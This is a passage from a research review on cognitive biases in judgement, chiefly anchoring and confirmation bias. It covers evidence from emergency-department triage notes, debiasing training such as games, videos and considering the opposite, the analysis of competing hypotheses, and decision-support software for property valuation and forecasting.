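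In *The Hoofbeats of Zebras*, the physician Dinerstein objected that the study contains no evidence that any delay harmed patients. Ly and colleagues conceded this and thought anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis overall. Because so few notes named heart failure, the 4.6-point drop amounts to about 200 missing tests across 104 hospitals in eight years.

### Other explanations for the drop in testing

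JournalFeed's *Anchoring does triage information bias our workup* pointed out that nurses do not mention heart failure at random. About 44% of the patients whose notes mentioned it had been in hospital for heart failure in the previous year, compared with about 26% of the others. Patients with heart failure in their notes were also less likely to have a fast heart rate (14% against 21%) or low oxygen (7% against 13%), so physicians had some reason to suspect a clot less often.

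Adjusting for these differences reduced the testing gap only from 5.2 to 4.6 points, and a smaller sample of closely matched patients gave similar results. But the records lacked some details a physician would notice, such as swollen legs or coughing up blood. The nurse might also have known that a patient kept coming back with heart failure.

Ly and colleagues also could not exclude the possibility that the patients themselves influenced the physicians. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" will probably tell the physician the same thing. In that case the note would only record the influence, and removing it would change nothing. Ly and colleagues replied that such remarks, if they occurred, did not seem to indicate a different risk of embolism either. That supports the view that physicians gave the suggestion too much weight, but it doesn't show whether the suggestion came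 from the note or the patient.

The 15-minute delay is weaker evidence than the drop in testing. Before adjustment, the delay was 8.3 minutes and not statistically significant. Dinerstein noted that the time to a test also depends on how busy the scanner is and who can take the patient there, and JournalFeed added that physicians order some of the tests for other reasons. Even so, the drop in embolism tests and the rise in heart-failure tests are consistent with each other, and a busy scanner would not explain both.

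### Anchoring or confirmation bias

Medical writers use "anchoring" more loosely than the psychologists who ran experiments with numbers. AHRQ PSNet's *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making* (2023), a summary on a US government patient-safety website, defines it as focusing on an initial diagnosis despite later evidence to the contrary, which could equally describe confirmation bias.

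Physicians anchor on numbers. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues found the effect among 124 medical staff and trainees who read scenarios that included a value from an earlier assessment. It did not vary significantly with their level of training. A diagnosis can also be an anchor if it is expressed as a probability. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* describes medical anchoring as leaving a probability too close to its starting value. For example, a physician who reads "heart failure" might start at 80% and lower that estimate too little as the examination proceeds.

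Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argued that researchers often confuse the two biases. They criticized an experiment using vignettes (short written cases) in which a patient's suggestion of a serious illness swayed physicians' diagnoses. They wrote that an anchor can work even if it is meaningless and affects how people weigh information at the start, whereas a suggested illness is a hypothesis, which can bias how physicians seek and judge all later information.

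Martínez and Martínez proposed an experiment to separate the biases by varying two things. Some physicians would get a meaningless cue, such as being told this is their 47th patient today, and others a suggested diagnosis. Within each group, half would write down their own ideas before the cue and half afterwards. A shift after the meaningless cue would have to be anchoring. The researchers would also record which tests physicians asked for, since a preference for tests that could support the suggestion would point to confirmation bias.

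The VA physicians showed something like that preference, ordering more tests for heart failure and fewer for embolism, but this evidence is not conclusive. A normal result on a heart-failure test would count against the diagnosis, so ordering one may be the sensible positive testing that Klayman and Ha described. Physicians who thought heart failure more likely would order the same tests, however they had reached that view.

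Better evidence of confirmation bias comes from an experiment in which every physician saw the same findings. In *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) gave 102 family physicians three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The opening details favoured one diagnosis, and the next few findings favoured neither. A separate group of 36 physicians rated the same findings outside the cases, to show how physicians judged them with no diagnosis in mind.

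One case in the 2012 study was a breathless patient with either heart failure or chronic lung disease. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, reused it and another case with 50 family physicians. In both studies, physicians rated findings that supported both diagnoses equally as favouring whichever one they already thought more likely, which is called biased assimilation. The effect size (d) was about 0.7 on the original rating scale. The 2012 study presented contrary findings in only one case, and 56% of the physicians who had leaned towards the suggested diagnosis in that case stayed with it.

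Anchoring and confirmation bias may often occur in sequence. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* reviewed 30 emergency cases and listed anchoring in 16 of them, usually as the first or second error, and confirmation bias in 10, on average as the fifth. These labels are uncertain. In a study cited by Martínez and Martínez, even experts on diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case showed. The triage note seems closer to a hypothesis than to a random number, but the VA records cannot show how physicians used it in their reasoning.

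### Showing symptoms before labels

Ly and colleagues suggested giving physicians the patient's general signs and symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. Software could do this by hiding the words "heart failure" in the triage note until the physician had examined the patient and listed some possible causes. The study only compared notes that nurses had written during routine work, and did not test this or any other remedy.

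The case for hiding the label depends partly on which bias is involved. If the note acts as a simple anchor, a delay might be enough, and Martínez and Martínez thought this could help. If any early hypothesis leads physicians to misread later findings, they could get the same hypothesis from the patient or the medical record and would still need help weighing the evidence.

In a small experiment, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, had 44 Dutch medical interns diagnose six written cases and analysed the answers of 39. The referral letters suggested the correct diagnosis, a wrong one or none. Interns listed an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. Their accuracy did not differ significantly with the type of letter.

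Hiding a suggested diagnosis can also deprive physicians of useful help. In a case of ovarian torsion (a twisted ovary), 6 of 12 interns got the diagnosis right when the letter suggested it, compared with 2 of 12 when it suggested nothing. These numbers are too small to prove much, and experienced physicians might respond differently. Emergency physicians interviewed for *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* disagreed about when software should suggest diagnoses. Some feared that an early list would anchor them, while others thought it would protect them from tunnel vision.

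A trial could randomly hide the label for half of the patients whose notes named heart failure. By a standard calculation, it would need about 730 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4.6-point change in testing. Detecting the difference in embolisms found during the visit would require about 11,000 patients in each group. The two groups together would be roughly five times the number of patients who had such notes in all 104 hospitals over eight years.

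## Training people to correct themselves

A physician who has learnt to question a first impression may not need software to hide it. People can also apply what they have learnt to other jobs and decisions, whereas a redesigned triage screen helps only in the hospitals that install it. Software that counteracts a bias is worth its cost only if it does more than training can, and training at its cheapest is a single instruction.

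### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments with 150 participants, comparing an instruction to consider the opposite of one's first judgement with a request to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In one, on biased assimilation, participants judged new evidence on a social issue. The other examined how people test an impression of someone's personality.

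Some participants were told to ask themselves, when rating a study, whether they would have given it the same rating if it had reached the opposite result. Others received materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than a request to be fair did.

People asked to be fair probably think they already are, so the request gives them nothing to do differently. Asking how they would have judged a study with the opposite result gives them something specific to check. A supporter of the death penalty who has just dismissed a study for comparing neighbouring states can ask whether they would have accepted the same comparison if the result had supported their view.

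People can also take the check too far. The doctor who was 90% sure of a treatment had good reason to trust a favourable study more than an unfavourable one. Forcing the two ratings to match would have closed the gap but discarded some of the doctor's knowledge.

### Arguing against an asking price

The same technique can reduce anchoring. In an experiment reported in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), a man took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers and asked whether a small dent was worth repairing. They could inspect the car, and he told them its age and mileage. He also told some of them that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low.

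Half of the experts then gave their own estimate. The man told the other half that a friend had called the high figure too high, or the low figure too low, and asked them for reasons against that figure. These experts gave their estimates only after answering.

| Figure the expert heard | Average estimate without counter-arguments | Average estimate with counter-arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
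| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference | 1,043 | 347 |

The anchors were 2,200 marks apart. Counter-arguments reduced the anchoring index, calculated here from averages, by about two thirds, from 0.47 (1,043 ÷ 2,200) to 0.16 (347 ÷ 2,200). The reduction was statistically significant, but each group had only 15 experts, so the true reduction could be quite different.

Counter-arguments did not make all the estimates more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Among the experts who heard 5,000 marks, the average estimate was within that range without counter-arguments but below it with them. Among those who heard 2,800 marks, counter-arguments moved the average closer to the range.

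Mussweiler and colleagues considered whether the mechanics had been too polite to contradict a customer until they were asked for counter-arguments. They thought this unlikely, because the request also raised estimates given after the low figure, and a mechanic would not offend a customer by valuing his car more highly than he did. A simpler problem is that the friend's opinion was itself information. A mechanic who hears that one person thinks 5,000 marks is fair and another thinks it is too much has some reason to go lower.

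Their second experiment avoided both problems. They asked 31 students to estimate the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would be the opposition's candidate. The anchors were 20% and 80%, which the students believed a random device had chosen. Before estimating, some students listed three reasons why each event would happen, some listed three reasons why it would not, and the rest listed none. The table shows the average estimates in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

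| Anchor | No reasons | Reasons why it would happen | Reasons why it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.39 | 0.12 | −0.67 |

The reasons shifted the answers in the expected direction, but the gap between high-anchor and low-anchor answers did not reliably shrink. Arguing against an anchor apparently shifts answers away from it without removing the anchor's own effect, and the shift can be larger than that effect. Students who argued against a high anchor gave lower answers (−0.26) than students who argued against a low one (0.12), the reverse of the usual order. With about ten students in each group, the reversal could be chance.

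This also helps explain why warnings tend to fail. In 1996 Wilson and colleagues told people about anchoring, including which way the anchor would pull them, and their estimates were just as anchored as before. As with the estimates of causes of death, people who had heard about the bias still had to guess how large a correction to make. Mussweiler and colleagues argued that people can consider the opposite without knowing the size of the bias, or even its direction. That claim is too strong, because in both of their experiments the researchers chose which side people should argue. People working alone have to choose for themselves, and if the anchor had not influenced them, their arguments may make a good estimate worse.

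Mussweiler and colleagues derived the remedy from the selective accessibility account, but it does not depend on that account being right, because thinking of rust and high mileage gives a mechanic more information to use in a judgement.

### How many reasons to ask for

A longer list of counter-arguments is not necessarily better. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) warned in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* that too much counter-evidence can itself bias a decision. This could happen, for example, through the kind of overshoot seen in the election experiment.

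Difficulty is another possible cause. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways a historical conflict could have ended differently saw the real outcome as more predictable, as if struggling to find ten had convinced them that there were few. This explanation relies on the doubtful ease-of-retrieval effect, so the danger may be smaller than it once seemed. Asking for two or three reasons is still sensible, since it takes less time and avoids the possible risk.

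In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, Wong (2024) asked for two. The 406 participants in the main experiment had evaluated suppliers for an average of nearly seven years. They first saw a supplier's cost score from the previous year, which was either 2 or 8. They then rated its recent performance on cost, quality, service and delivery, each from 1 to 9. Everyone saw the same information about its recent performance.

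Without debiasing, people who had seen last year's score of 8 rated the supplier's current costs at 6.21 on average, compared with 4.58 for those who had seen a 2. Those who had seen the 8 also rated quality, service and delivery higher. Some participants first had to write two reasons why last year's score was too high or too low. This lowered the average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75 (d = 0.33) among those who had seen the 8, but made no significant difference among those who had seen the 2.

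Even the improvement is doubtful, because Wong seems to have used one-sided tests, and the cost result would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. Wong also found no significant evidence that debiasing changed the gap between high and low anchors on any of the four ratings, but did find such evidence for how likely people were to use the supplier again.

Another group prepared before seeing last year's score by imagining the best possible supplier as a 9 and the worst as a 1. This raised cost ratings from 4.57 to 5.04 among participants shown the low score but had no effect among those shown the high one. Wong recommended different techniques for high and low anchors, but the evidence is too weak to support such a precise rule. A past score is also a relevant anchor, although Wong told participants that past performance did not necessarily indicate current performance.

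### A computer game and a video

An instruction works only if somebody gives it at the right moment. Longer training is meant to make people remember it without being prompted. The best-known attempt, *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), compared a computer game of about 60 minutes with a video of about 30. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded the work.

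In the first experiment, the training covered confirmation bias, the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people, and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character when the situation is responsible. In the second, it covered anchoring and two other biases. Neither experiment covered availability. In total, 481 people completed the laboratory sessions. Of these, 388 took an online follow-up test, eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve weeks later in the second.

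In the first game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a missing neighbour and has to make decisions on limited evidence. The game records how biased those decisions are. At the end of each of its three levels, the player goes through a review:

- Experts define the biases and give examples from professional life.
- The player sees how biased each decision was and how to avoid the error.
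- The player solves practice problems and gets immediate feedback.

In one practice problem, a baker replaces the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour, and the cake turns out well. The player has to test whether the honey was responsible. It is better to bake the next cake with sugar, keeping the margarine and brown flour, than to use honey again, as many people would. If the cake with sugar is just as good, the honey was not the reason. In the second game, on anchoring, players who gave biased answers received extra practice questions.

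The videos defined the same biases, acted out examples and suggested remedies, but they offered no practice or personal feedback. Morewedge and colleagues tested everyone before the training, immediately afterwards and at the follow-up, with different questions each time. The table shows how far scores fell from the first test, as an effect size.

| Bias and training | Immediately after | At follow-up |
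|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias, game | 1.09 | 0.58 (8 weeks) |
| Confirmation bias, video | 0.38 | 0.26 (8 weeks) |
| Anchoring, game | 0.70 | 0.63 (12 weeks) |
| Anchoring, video | 0.80 | 0.66 (12 weeks) |

These figures measure change within the same people, so they are not directly comparable with effect sizes from separate groups. The game clearly reduced confirmation bias more than the video did, although about half of the game's effect had gone after eight weeks. The two reduced anchoring equally well, which suggests that personal feedback added little there.

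Immediately after training, people who watched the videos were better at naming biases than people who played the game. In the first experiment, the video group's knowledge score rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the game group's rose from 36 to 59. But the game reduced bias more, which suggests that defining confirmation bias and avoiding it are different skills.

Players also improved on kinds of problem the game had not taught. The test included six kinds of problem on confirmation bias, and players had practised only three. For the other three, the effect size was 0.79 immediately after the game and 0.65 eight weeks later. But the test followed a lesson on bias, so players had a strong hint about what to look for.

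The main weakness of both experiments is that every participant received training. Without an untrained group, we can't tell how much people improved because they had already taken a similar test. Later research by Rhodes and colleagues suggests that this matters, because people who watched a video unrelated to bias were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who had played the games.

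### A decision about a motor race

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the first game helped when nobody mentioned bias. The participants were graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school that offered them the game as free training in managerial decisions. They also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary courses. Different staff ran the game and the case, and nobody told the students that the two were connected.

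In the case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, each student led a motor-racing team and decided whether to enter a race. The story and the prize money favoured racing, but the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. To see this, students had to compare a graph of past engine failures with a separate graph of races without failures. The failures alone showed no clear link with temperature.

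Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, so about one student in every seven or eight made a better decision after the training. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 26 points. The rate of racing was 19% lower among students who had played. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* first reported this relative reduction as 29%, but its current abstract gives the correct figure.

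In the study by Sellier and colleagues, students picked their own training sessions, and those whose session fell before the case counted as trained, so the groups were not randomly assigned. Keener or more careful students might have signed up for earlier sessions. The trained group did score higher on a short test of whether people reflect before answering (2.44 against 2.18 out of 3), although the training game may have caused that difference.

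To check for this problem, Sellier and colleagues adjusted for that score, grades and several other characteristics, and the effect remained. They also compared just the 50 students who had played within a day of the case, before or after it, since these students should have been more alike. Of these, half of the trained students chose to race, compared with 85.7% of the untrained ones. But the published adjustments left out degree programme, even though the three programmes took the case in separate courses. Sellier and colleagues also had not preregistered their analysis.

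It is also unclear what the students had learnt. In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it. This is a little surprising, because the training urges people to look for contrary evidence. The students may also have written their arguments to justify a decision they had already made.

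The training may have made students more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but confidence did not explain the effect on their choices. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have been a better test, because overly cautious students would have made more mistakes in it.

### Retention and transfer

Training is useful at work only if its effects last (retention) and people apply it to different problems (transfer). In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) searched for studies that had measured bias at least two weeks after training, or had measured real behaviour in a different setting. Only 12 articles, containing 17 experiments, qualified. Of these, only the motor-race experiment tested real transfer.

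Eleven of the 12 articles were about games or videos, and most covered the same few biases, which matter to intelligence analysts. The games usually reduced confirmation bias for at least eight weeks, and in several trials the effect lasted better after a second session. Videos were less reliable. In two of the trials that Korteling and colleagues described (Clegg and colleagues; Shaw and colleagues), a video did not reduce confirmation bias.

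Results for anchoring are less consistent. Lee and colleagues tested a game and a slideshow lecture with 301 people, and neither reduced anchoring by itself. People who received both improved, and the improvement lasted four weeks.

Aczel and colleagues tested three hours of group training on ten biases, including anchoring, on students in Hungary. Fifty students compared different examples of each bias to work out what they had in common, another 50 only learnt about the biases, and 54 received no training. Four weeks later, the students who had compared examples did better only on statistical problems, such as allowing for the size of a sample. Spreading three hours over ten biases may have left too little time for each.

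Korteling and colleagues declined to draw any conclusion about anchoring, because the questionnaires were unreliable. In Morewedge and colleagues' experiment, the anchoring test's reliability was between 0.52 and 0.62, below the usual minimum of 0.7. But a test that is unreliable for individuals can still detect a change in a group's average. The lack of an untrained group is a better reason to doubt the experiment's anchoring result.

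On transfer, Korteling and colleagues wrote that the game had helped about 19% of the students in the motor-racing study, which they called marginal. They appear to have misread the figure, which is the relative fall in bad decisions, not the share of students helped. They also suspected that the students had learnt only to look for evidence against a stated hypothesis, and would still favour their own side when reading the news or recalling the past. Nobody has tested this. They concluded that there is too little evidence of benefit in real life, which is fair, but mostly because there are few studies, not because studies have repeatedly found no benefit.

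Wong's later experiment does not show whether training lasts, because participants used each technique within minutes of reading about it. Someone who learns to consider the opposite must still notice, months later, that a supplier's old score is an anchor. Software could remind them, for example with an on-screen warning, and a chatbot could write the counter-arguments.

### Teaching physicians to tell similar diseases apart

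None of the trials in the review covered availability. The best evidence on training against it comes from Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues. In 2010 they reported an experiment with 36 internal medicine residents (physicians in specialist training) in Rotterdam. The residents first judged whether the diagnoses given for six written cases were correct. They then made quick diagnoses of eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different causes. The second-year residents, but not the first-year residents, did worse on these four than on the others, as if the disease they had just read about came to mind too readily.

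The residents then returned to the four misleading cases and used structured reflection. For their first diagnosis, they listed the findings that supported it, those that contradicted it and those they would have expected but did not see. They did the same for alternative diagnoses and then chose again. Their accuracy improved after this exercise, which is a thorough form of considering the opposite. But there was no comparison group that reconsidered the cases without structured reflection, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

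In a later experiment, published in 2020, Mamede and colleagues tried a different kind of training, teaching 91 residents in Brazil to compare diseases that look alike. Some residents studied causes of chronic diarrhoea and others studied causes of jaundice. They diagnosed practice cases, contrasted the possible diagnoses and got feedback. A week later, the researchers made one disease prominent in the residents' minds, then gave them cases that resembled it but had a different diagnosis.

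On these misleading cases, residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those who had studied the other group scored 0.24. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.05 to 0.27. On cases where nothing had primed a wrong answer, the training made no significant difference (0.36 against 0.41). Better knowledge of the diseases should have helped there too, so this odd result is a reason to replicate the study.

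If the result holds, residents who know which findings separate the two diseases can resist a misleading memory even if they do not notice their bias. This agrees with the evidence that people who know more about a topic anchor less. But learning to tell hepatitis from other causes of jaundice does not help a resident diagnose blood clots, so a hospital would have to repeat the exercise for every group of diseases that physicians confuse.

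### The evidence matrix

Intelligence agencies have tried a more general method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, developed it to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists all plausible hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst discards items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they can't help to choose between them, and then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

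This should counteract the form of confirmation bias in which people forget to ask how well the evidence fits the alternative. But counting the inconsistent items ignores how strong each one is. Suppose an analyst thinks a factory makes either fertiliser or explosives, and considers both equally likely at first. Two items count weakly against fertiliser, because each is 1.5 times as likely if the factory makes explosives. One item counts strongly against explosives, because it is 10 times as likely if the factory makes fertiliser.

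- By counting: two items against fertiliser and one against explosives, so the analyst chooses explosives
- By Bayes' rule: 10 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 4.4, so the odds are about 4.4 to 1 in favour of fertiliser

Some versions of the method give more weight to stronger evidence, but the analyst still has to choose the weights, and a favoured hypothesis can influence that choice too.

Controlled tests have produced mixed results. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the method reduced confirmation bias in a complex investigation, but only among people without professional experience in analysis. Experienced analysts may already use some of its steps, or may be less willing to change how they work.

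Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or to work as they liked on a problem with known correct probabilities. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps. The evidence that they showed less confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that the method made their judgements less consistent. The test is therefore better evidence of what happens when an agency teaches the method than of how well it would work if analysts followed it exactly.

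In a related report from 2018, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts trained in the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of untrained colleagues. Filling in a matrix can help people examine each item, but it gives them little help in combining the items into one answer. The researchers obtained much larger improvements by adjusting the analysts' probabilities mathematically and by averaging the answers of several analysts.

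## Software that warns, gives feedback or supplies a second estimate

Unlike training, software can help while someone is making a judgement, such as by showing a warning, a record of past errors or a second opinion. It can also correct an estimate afterwards without trying to change how the person thinks. Researchers have tested these methods mostly against anchoring, and often on property prices, because almost every buyer and valuer sees an asking price first.

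### A warning beside the list price

In 1987 Northcraft and Neale had students and estate agents tour a house and appraise it. Both groups gave higher values when the list price was higher. George, Duffy and Ahuja (2000), in *Countering the anchoring and adjustment bias with decision support systems*, tried to counter this effect with a house-appraisal program that displayed warnings alongside the list price, which they tested on 131 students. The students' appraisals still shifted towards the list price, and the program did not weaken the shift.

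George and colleagues suspected that the program's design was to blame. The program left the list price in view, and students who read the warning still had to guess how far and in which direction to correct their estimates.

Warnings have also failed against herding, the tendency to copy what others choose. Compen and colleagues found no benefit from them among 768 respondents. A full explanation may work no better than a short message. In *Anchor effects in appraisals* (2020), real estate students still anchored after a course that taught them about the effect.

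### Valuation software with more support

*Reducing The Property Appraisal Bias With Decision Support Systems* (Dust, Evans and colleagues, 2014) described three versions of valuation software. The first had no special support, the second explained anchoring with a written warning and a graph, and the third combined warnings with help texts and a clearer display of information.

Lausberg and Dust published the German results in 2017. In their experiment, 43 experts and 46 novices valued an office building after seeing its book value, the figure in the owner's accounts. Valuations from the full version of the software were more accurate and closer together, though only some of the statistical tests supported this. The version with just a warning was less convincing and still produced some extreme valuations. The full version also took longer, because people had to work through each step and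 compare sources of market data. Lausberg and Dust thought this extra work explained the improvement.

Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How (2019), in *Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems*, repeated the test in South Africa without the warning-only version. They asked 42 professional valuers and 46 students to value a fictitious office building in Cape Town, and deliberately set the owner's asking price low, at 11 million rand. The full version flagged implausible entries and, at the end, explained anchoring and offered a slider for changing the valuation.

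| Group | Standard version: average (standard deviation) | Full version: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional valuers | R14.52m (2.17) | R14.30m (1.85) |
| Students | R13.41m (2.06) | R12.40m (1.65) |

Valuations varied slightly less with the full version, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.885 for both groups combined). The averages show no sign of less anchoring either, since both groups' averages were closer to the low asking price with the full version than with the standard one.

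Evans and colleagues had no group that valued the building without an asking price, so they could not measure anchoring directly and looked instead at how people used the slider. Only 16 of the 41 people with the full version changed their valuation, and 9 of those moved it down, towards the asking price. The researchers suspected that the warning had confused participants.

When they left out these nine people, the average valuation rose by 1.37% after the warning. But the average cannot fall after leaving out everyone who moved down. With all 41 people included, the average valuation fell by 0.38%. The data therefore provide little support for the abstract's conclusion that the tool can help reduce anchoring.

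### Better information and better decisions

An aid can also make market information easier to find, which should help if people anchor because they are uncertain. Tidwell (2011), in *An Investigation into Appraisal Bias*, tested this with 60 commercial appraisers from Atlanta, who valued a vacant industrial plot in Illinois. Half could search and sort comparable sales in CoStar, a commercial property database, and the other half received the same sales in print. Within each half, ten appraisers saw a high valuation from an anonymous expert, ten saw a low one and ten saw none.

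Evans and colleagues, summarising the version that Tidwell published with Gallimore in 2014, report that the earlier opinion influenced the appraisers who had printed sales, though not equally in both directions. The appraisers using the database did not show this pattern. Both groups had the same facts, so the format seems to have made the difference, perhaps because a searchable table makes it easier to compare many sales.

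But with ten people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d was about 1.3 or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate anchoring effect among the database users.

Good information may also work better against some anchors than others. Ni, Arnott and Gao reported in 2019 that a business intelligence system, which gathers and displays company data, reduced the effect of an irrelevant anchor but not of one related to the task. That would limit the system's value at work, where most anchors are relevant, such as last year's budget.

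The best-known success is from marketing. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of a Marketing Decision Support System*, van Bruggen and colleagues (1998) found that people made better decisions with a system that helped them see which variables mattered. The researchers also reported that users of the system anchored less and so varied their decisions more as the market changed.

When people make the same kind of decision repeatedly, the anchor is likely to be their previous decision. A manager who spent £100,000 on advertising last quarter might spend £105,000 this quarter, even if conditions now justify £150,000. Larger changes between decisions could therefore mean less anchoring. But a manager who has learnt that advertising matters more than price will also change the advertising budget more, even if last quarter's figure still influences the decision. It is therefore less clear that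 anchoring fell than that performance rose.

The system helped most when people had little time pressure, and it was especially useful to less analytical people. Managers who take shortcuts because they are in a hurry might therefore gain less from it.

An aid for investors also improved decisions, but it is weak evidence about the three biases in this report. In *Incorporating cognitive support in investment DSS*, Bhandari (2005) gave 119 people six investment tasks, with feedback and graphs as support. Most participants showed biases, and the support significantly improved how most of them divided their money between investments. The tasks concerned framing (reacting differently to the same choice when the wording changes), representativeness (judging by resemblance, as with the engineers and lawyers) and ambiguity, but not anchoring, confirmation bias or availability. A graph that helps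 people see through a misleading description would not necessarily help them ignore an anchor such as an asking price.

### Changing the starting value

Sometimes the software supplies the anchor, in which case its designers can remove it. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) examines a method that turns people's preferences into scores. The 320 participants considered renting a flat, with rents from €700 to €1,500 a month and commutes from 5 to 20 km.

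To score the rents, an analyst looks for the midpoint in value, which need not be the midpoint in euros:

- The worst rent, €1,500, scores 0 and the best, €700, scores 1.
- The analyst suggests a rent, such as €1,000, and asks whether a cut from €1,500 to €1,000 is as welcome as a cut from €1,000 to €700.
- If it isn't, the analyst suggests other rents until the two cuts seem equally welcome. That rent scores 0.5.
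- The analyst repeats the process within each half to get the rents that score 0.25 and 0.75.

The first suggestion can act as an anchor. Suppose someone settles on €1,000 as the midpoint after hearing a low suggestion, but would have settled on €1,200 after a high one. With straight lines between the points, a flat at €1,100 scores 0.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. If its commute scores 0.5 and the two features count equally, its total is 0.45 or 0.55. Whether it beats a rival flat with a total of 0.5 therefore depends on which suggestion the person heard first.

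Nobody can look up the true value of a flat to a particular person, so Sun and colleagues used the participants' own preferences as the standard. Before the scoring, each participant helped to construct three flats that they liked equally, which meant the method should have given all three the same total. Two of the flats combined the best value on one feature with the worst on the other, which fixed their totals at 0.5 whatever the anchor. The third had intermediate values, so a total other than 0.5 would indicate a distortion.

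The starting value changed both the scores and the flats' totals. The effect was smaller when participants named the midpoint themselves without hearing a suggestion, or when they heard a low and a high suggestion in turn, so that each acted as a counter-anchor to the other. Buchanan and Corner's 1997 comparison also favours removing the starting value. They found that a fixed starting solution influenced people's final choice in one decision method, but found no significant anchoring in a method that let people search freely.

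Removing the starting value is the simpler remedy when it contains no information, as with an analyst's arbitrary suggestion. When people can't avoid the starting value, a counter-anchor is more useful, but somebody has to choose one. Sun and colleagues warned that people may overcorrect if the counter-anchor is implausible, and that repeating the procedure for every judgement is tiring.

A counter-anchor can also be a scenario. Lausberg and colleagues asked 152 property experts for the most a buyer should pay for a property, and the offering price influenced their answers. Considering a worst case significantly reduced this influence. But a worst case tends to lower the estimate whatever the offering price, so using one makes sense only where the anchor is likely to be too high.

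### Feedback on past errors

A program that records people's estimates can show them their own errors instead of warning them about errors in general. Balla and Setzer, in *Debiasing judgmental decisions by providing individual error pattern feedback*, built a system that does this in four steps:

- The user makes a series of numerical estimates, each with a range that shows how certain they are.
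- The program compares the estimates with the true values and calculates the average percentage error. Errors of +30%, +20% and +10% give an average of +20%.
- It shows the user this average.
- The user makes new estimates and decides each time whether to allow for the error.

The last step matters because a person may be good at some kinds of estimate and bad at others. Balla and Setzer mixed questions from several categories without telling participants what the categories were. They reported that participants applied the feedback to some questions but not others, and that the participants' overall bias and error fell.

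This kind of feedback includes the direction and size of the error, so it avoids the main problem with a general warning. It also differs from giving people only the correct answers, which had little benefit in much of the earlier research that Balla and Setzer reviewed. But in an experiment by Benson and Önkal, among people who forecast football results for four weeks, those who received feedback on their own performance became more accurate.

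An average error can still hide a bias. Someone who guesses 30% too high after high anchors and 30% too low after low ones has an average error of zero, so the program would show no bias. To reveal anchoring, it would have to record the anchors and report errors separately for high and low ones.

Feedback also needs a correct answer, which some professions lack. Tidwell noted that nobody can observe a property's true market value, so appraisers judge their work by other signals, such as whether a client accepts it. In a 2001 study by Hansz and Diaz, commercial appraisers who learnt that a property had sold for more than their valuation gave significantly higher values to the next, unrelated property. Those who learnt that their valuation had been too high did not significantly lower the next one. A program that reported the gap between valuation and sale price as an error might therefore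 teach appraisers to value everything higher.

### Correcting the estimate by arithmetic

If a person's error is stable, a program can correct it without telling them. Suppose a builder habitually estimates costs 20% too high, so that a job costing £10,000 gets an estimate of £12,000:

- Corrected estimate = estimate ÷ 1.2
- £12,000 ÷ 1.2 = £10,000

Taking 20% off the estimate would give £9,600, which is slightly too low, because the error is 20% of the true cost, not of the estimate. The program's corrected figure is right, but the builder is as biased as before, and the next estimate will also be 20% too high. The correction doesn't help a customer who asks the builder directly instead of using the program's figure.

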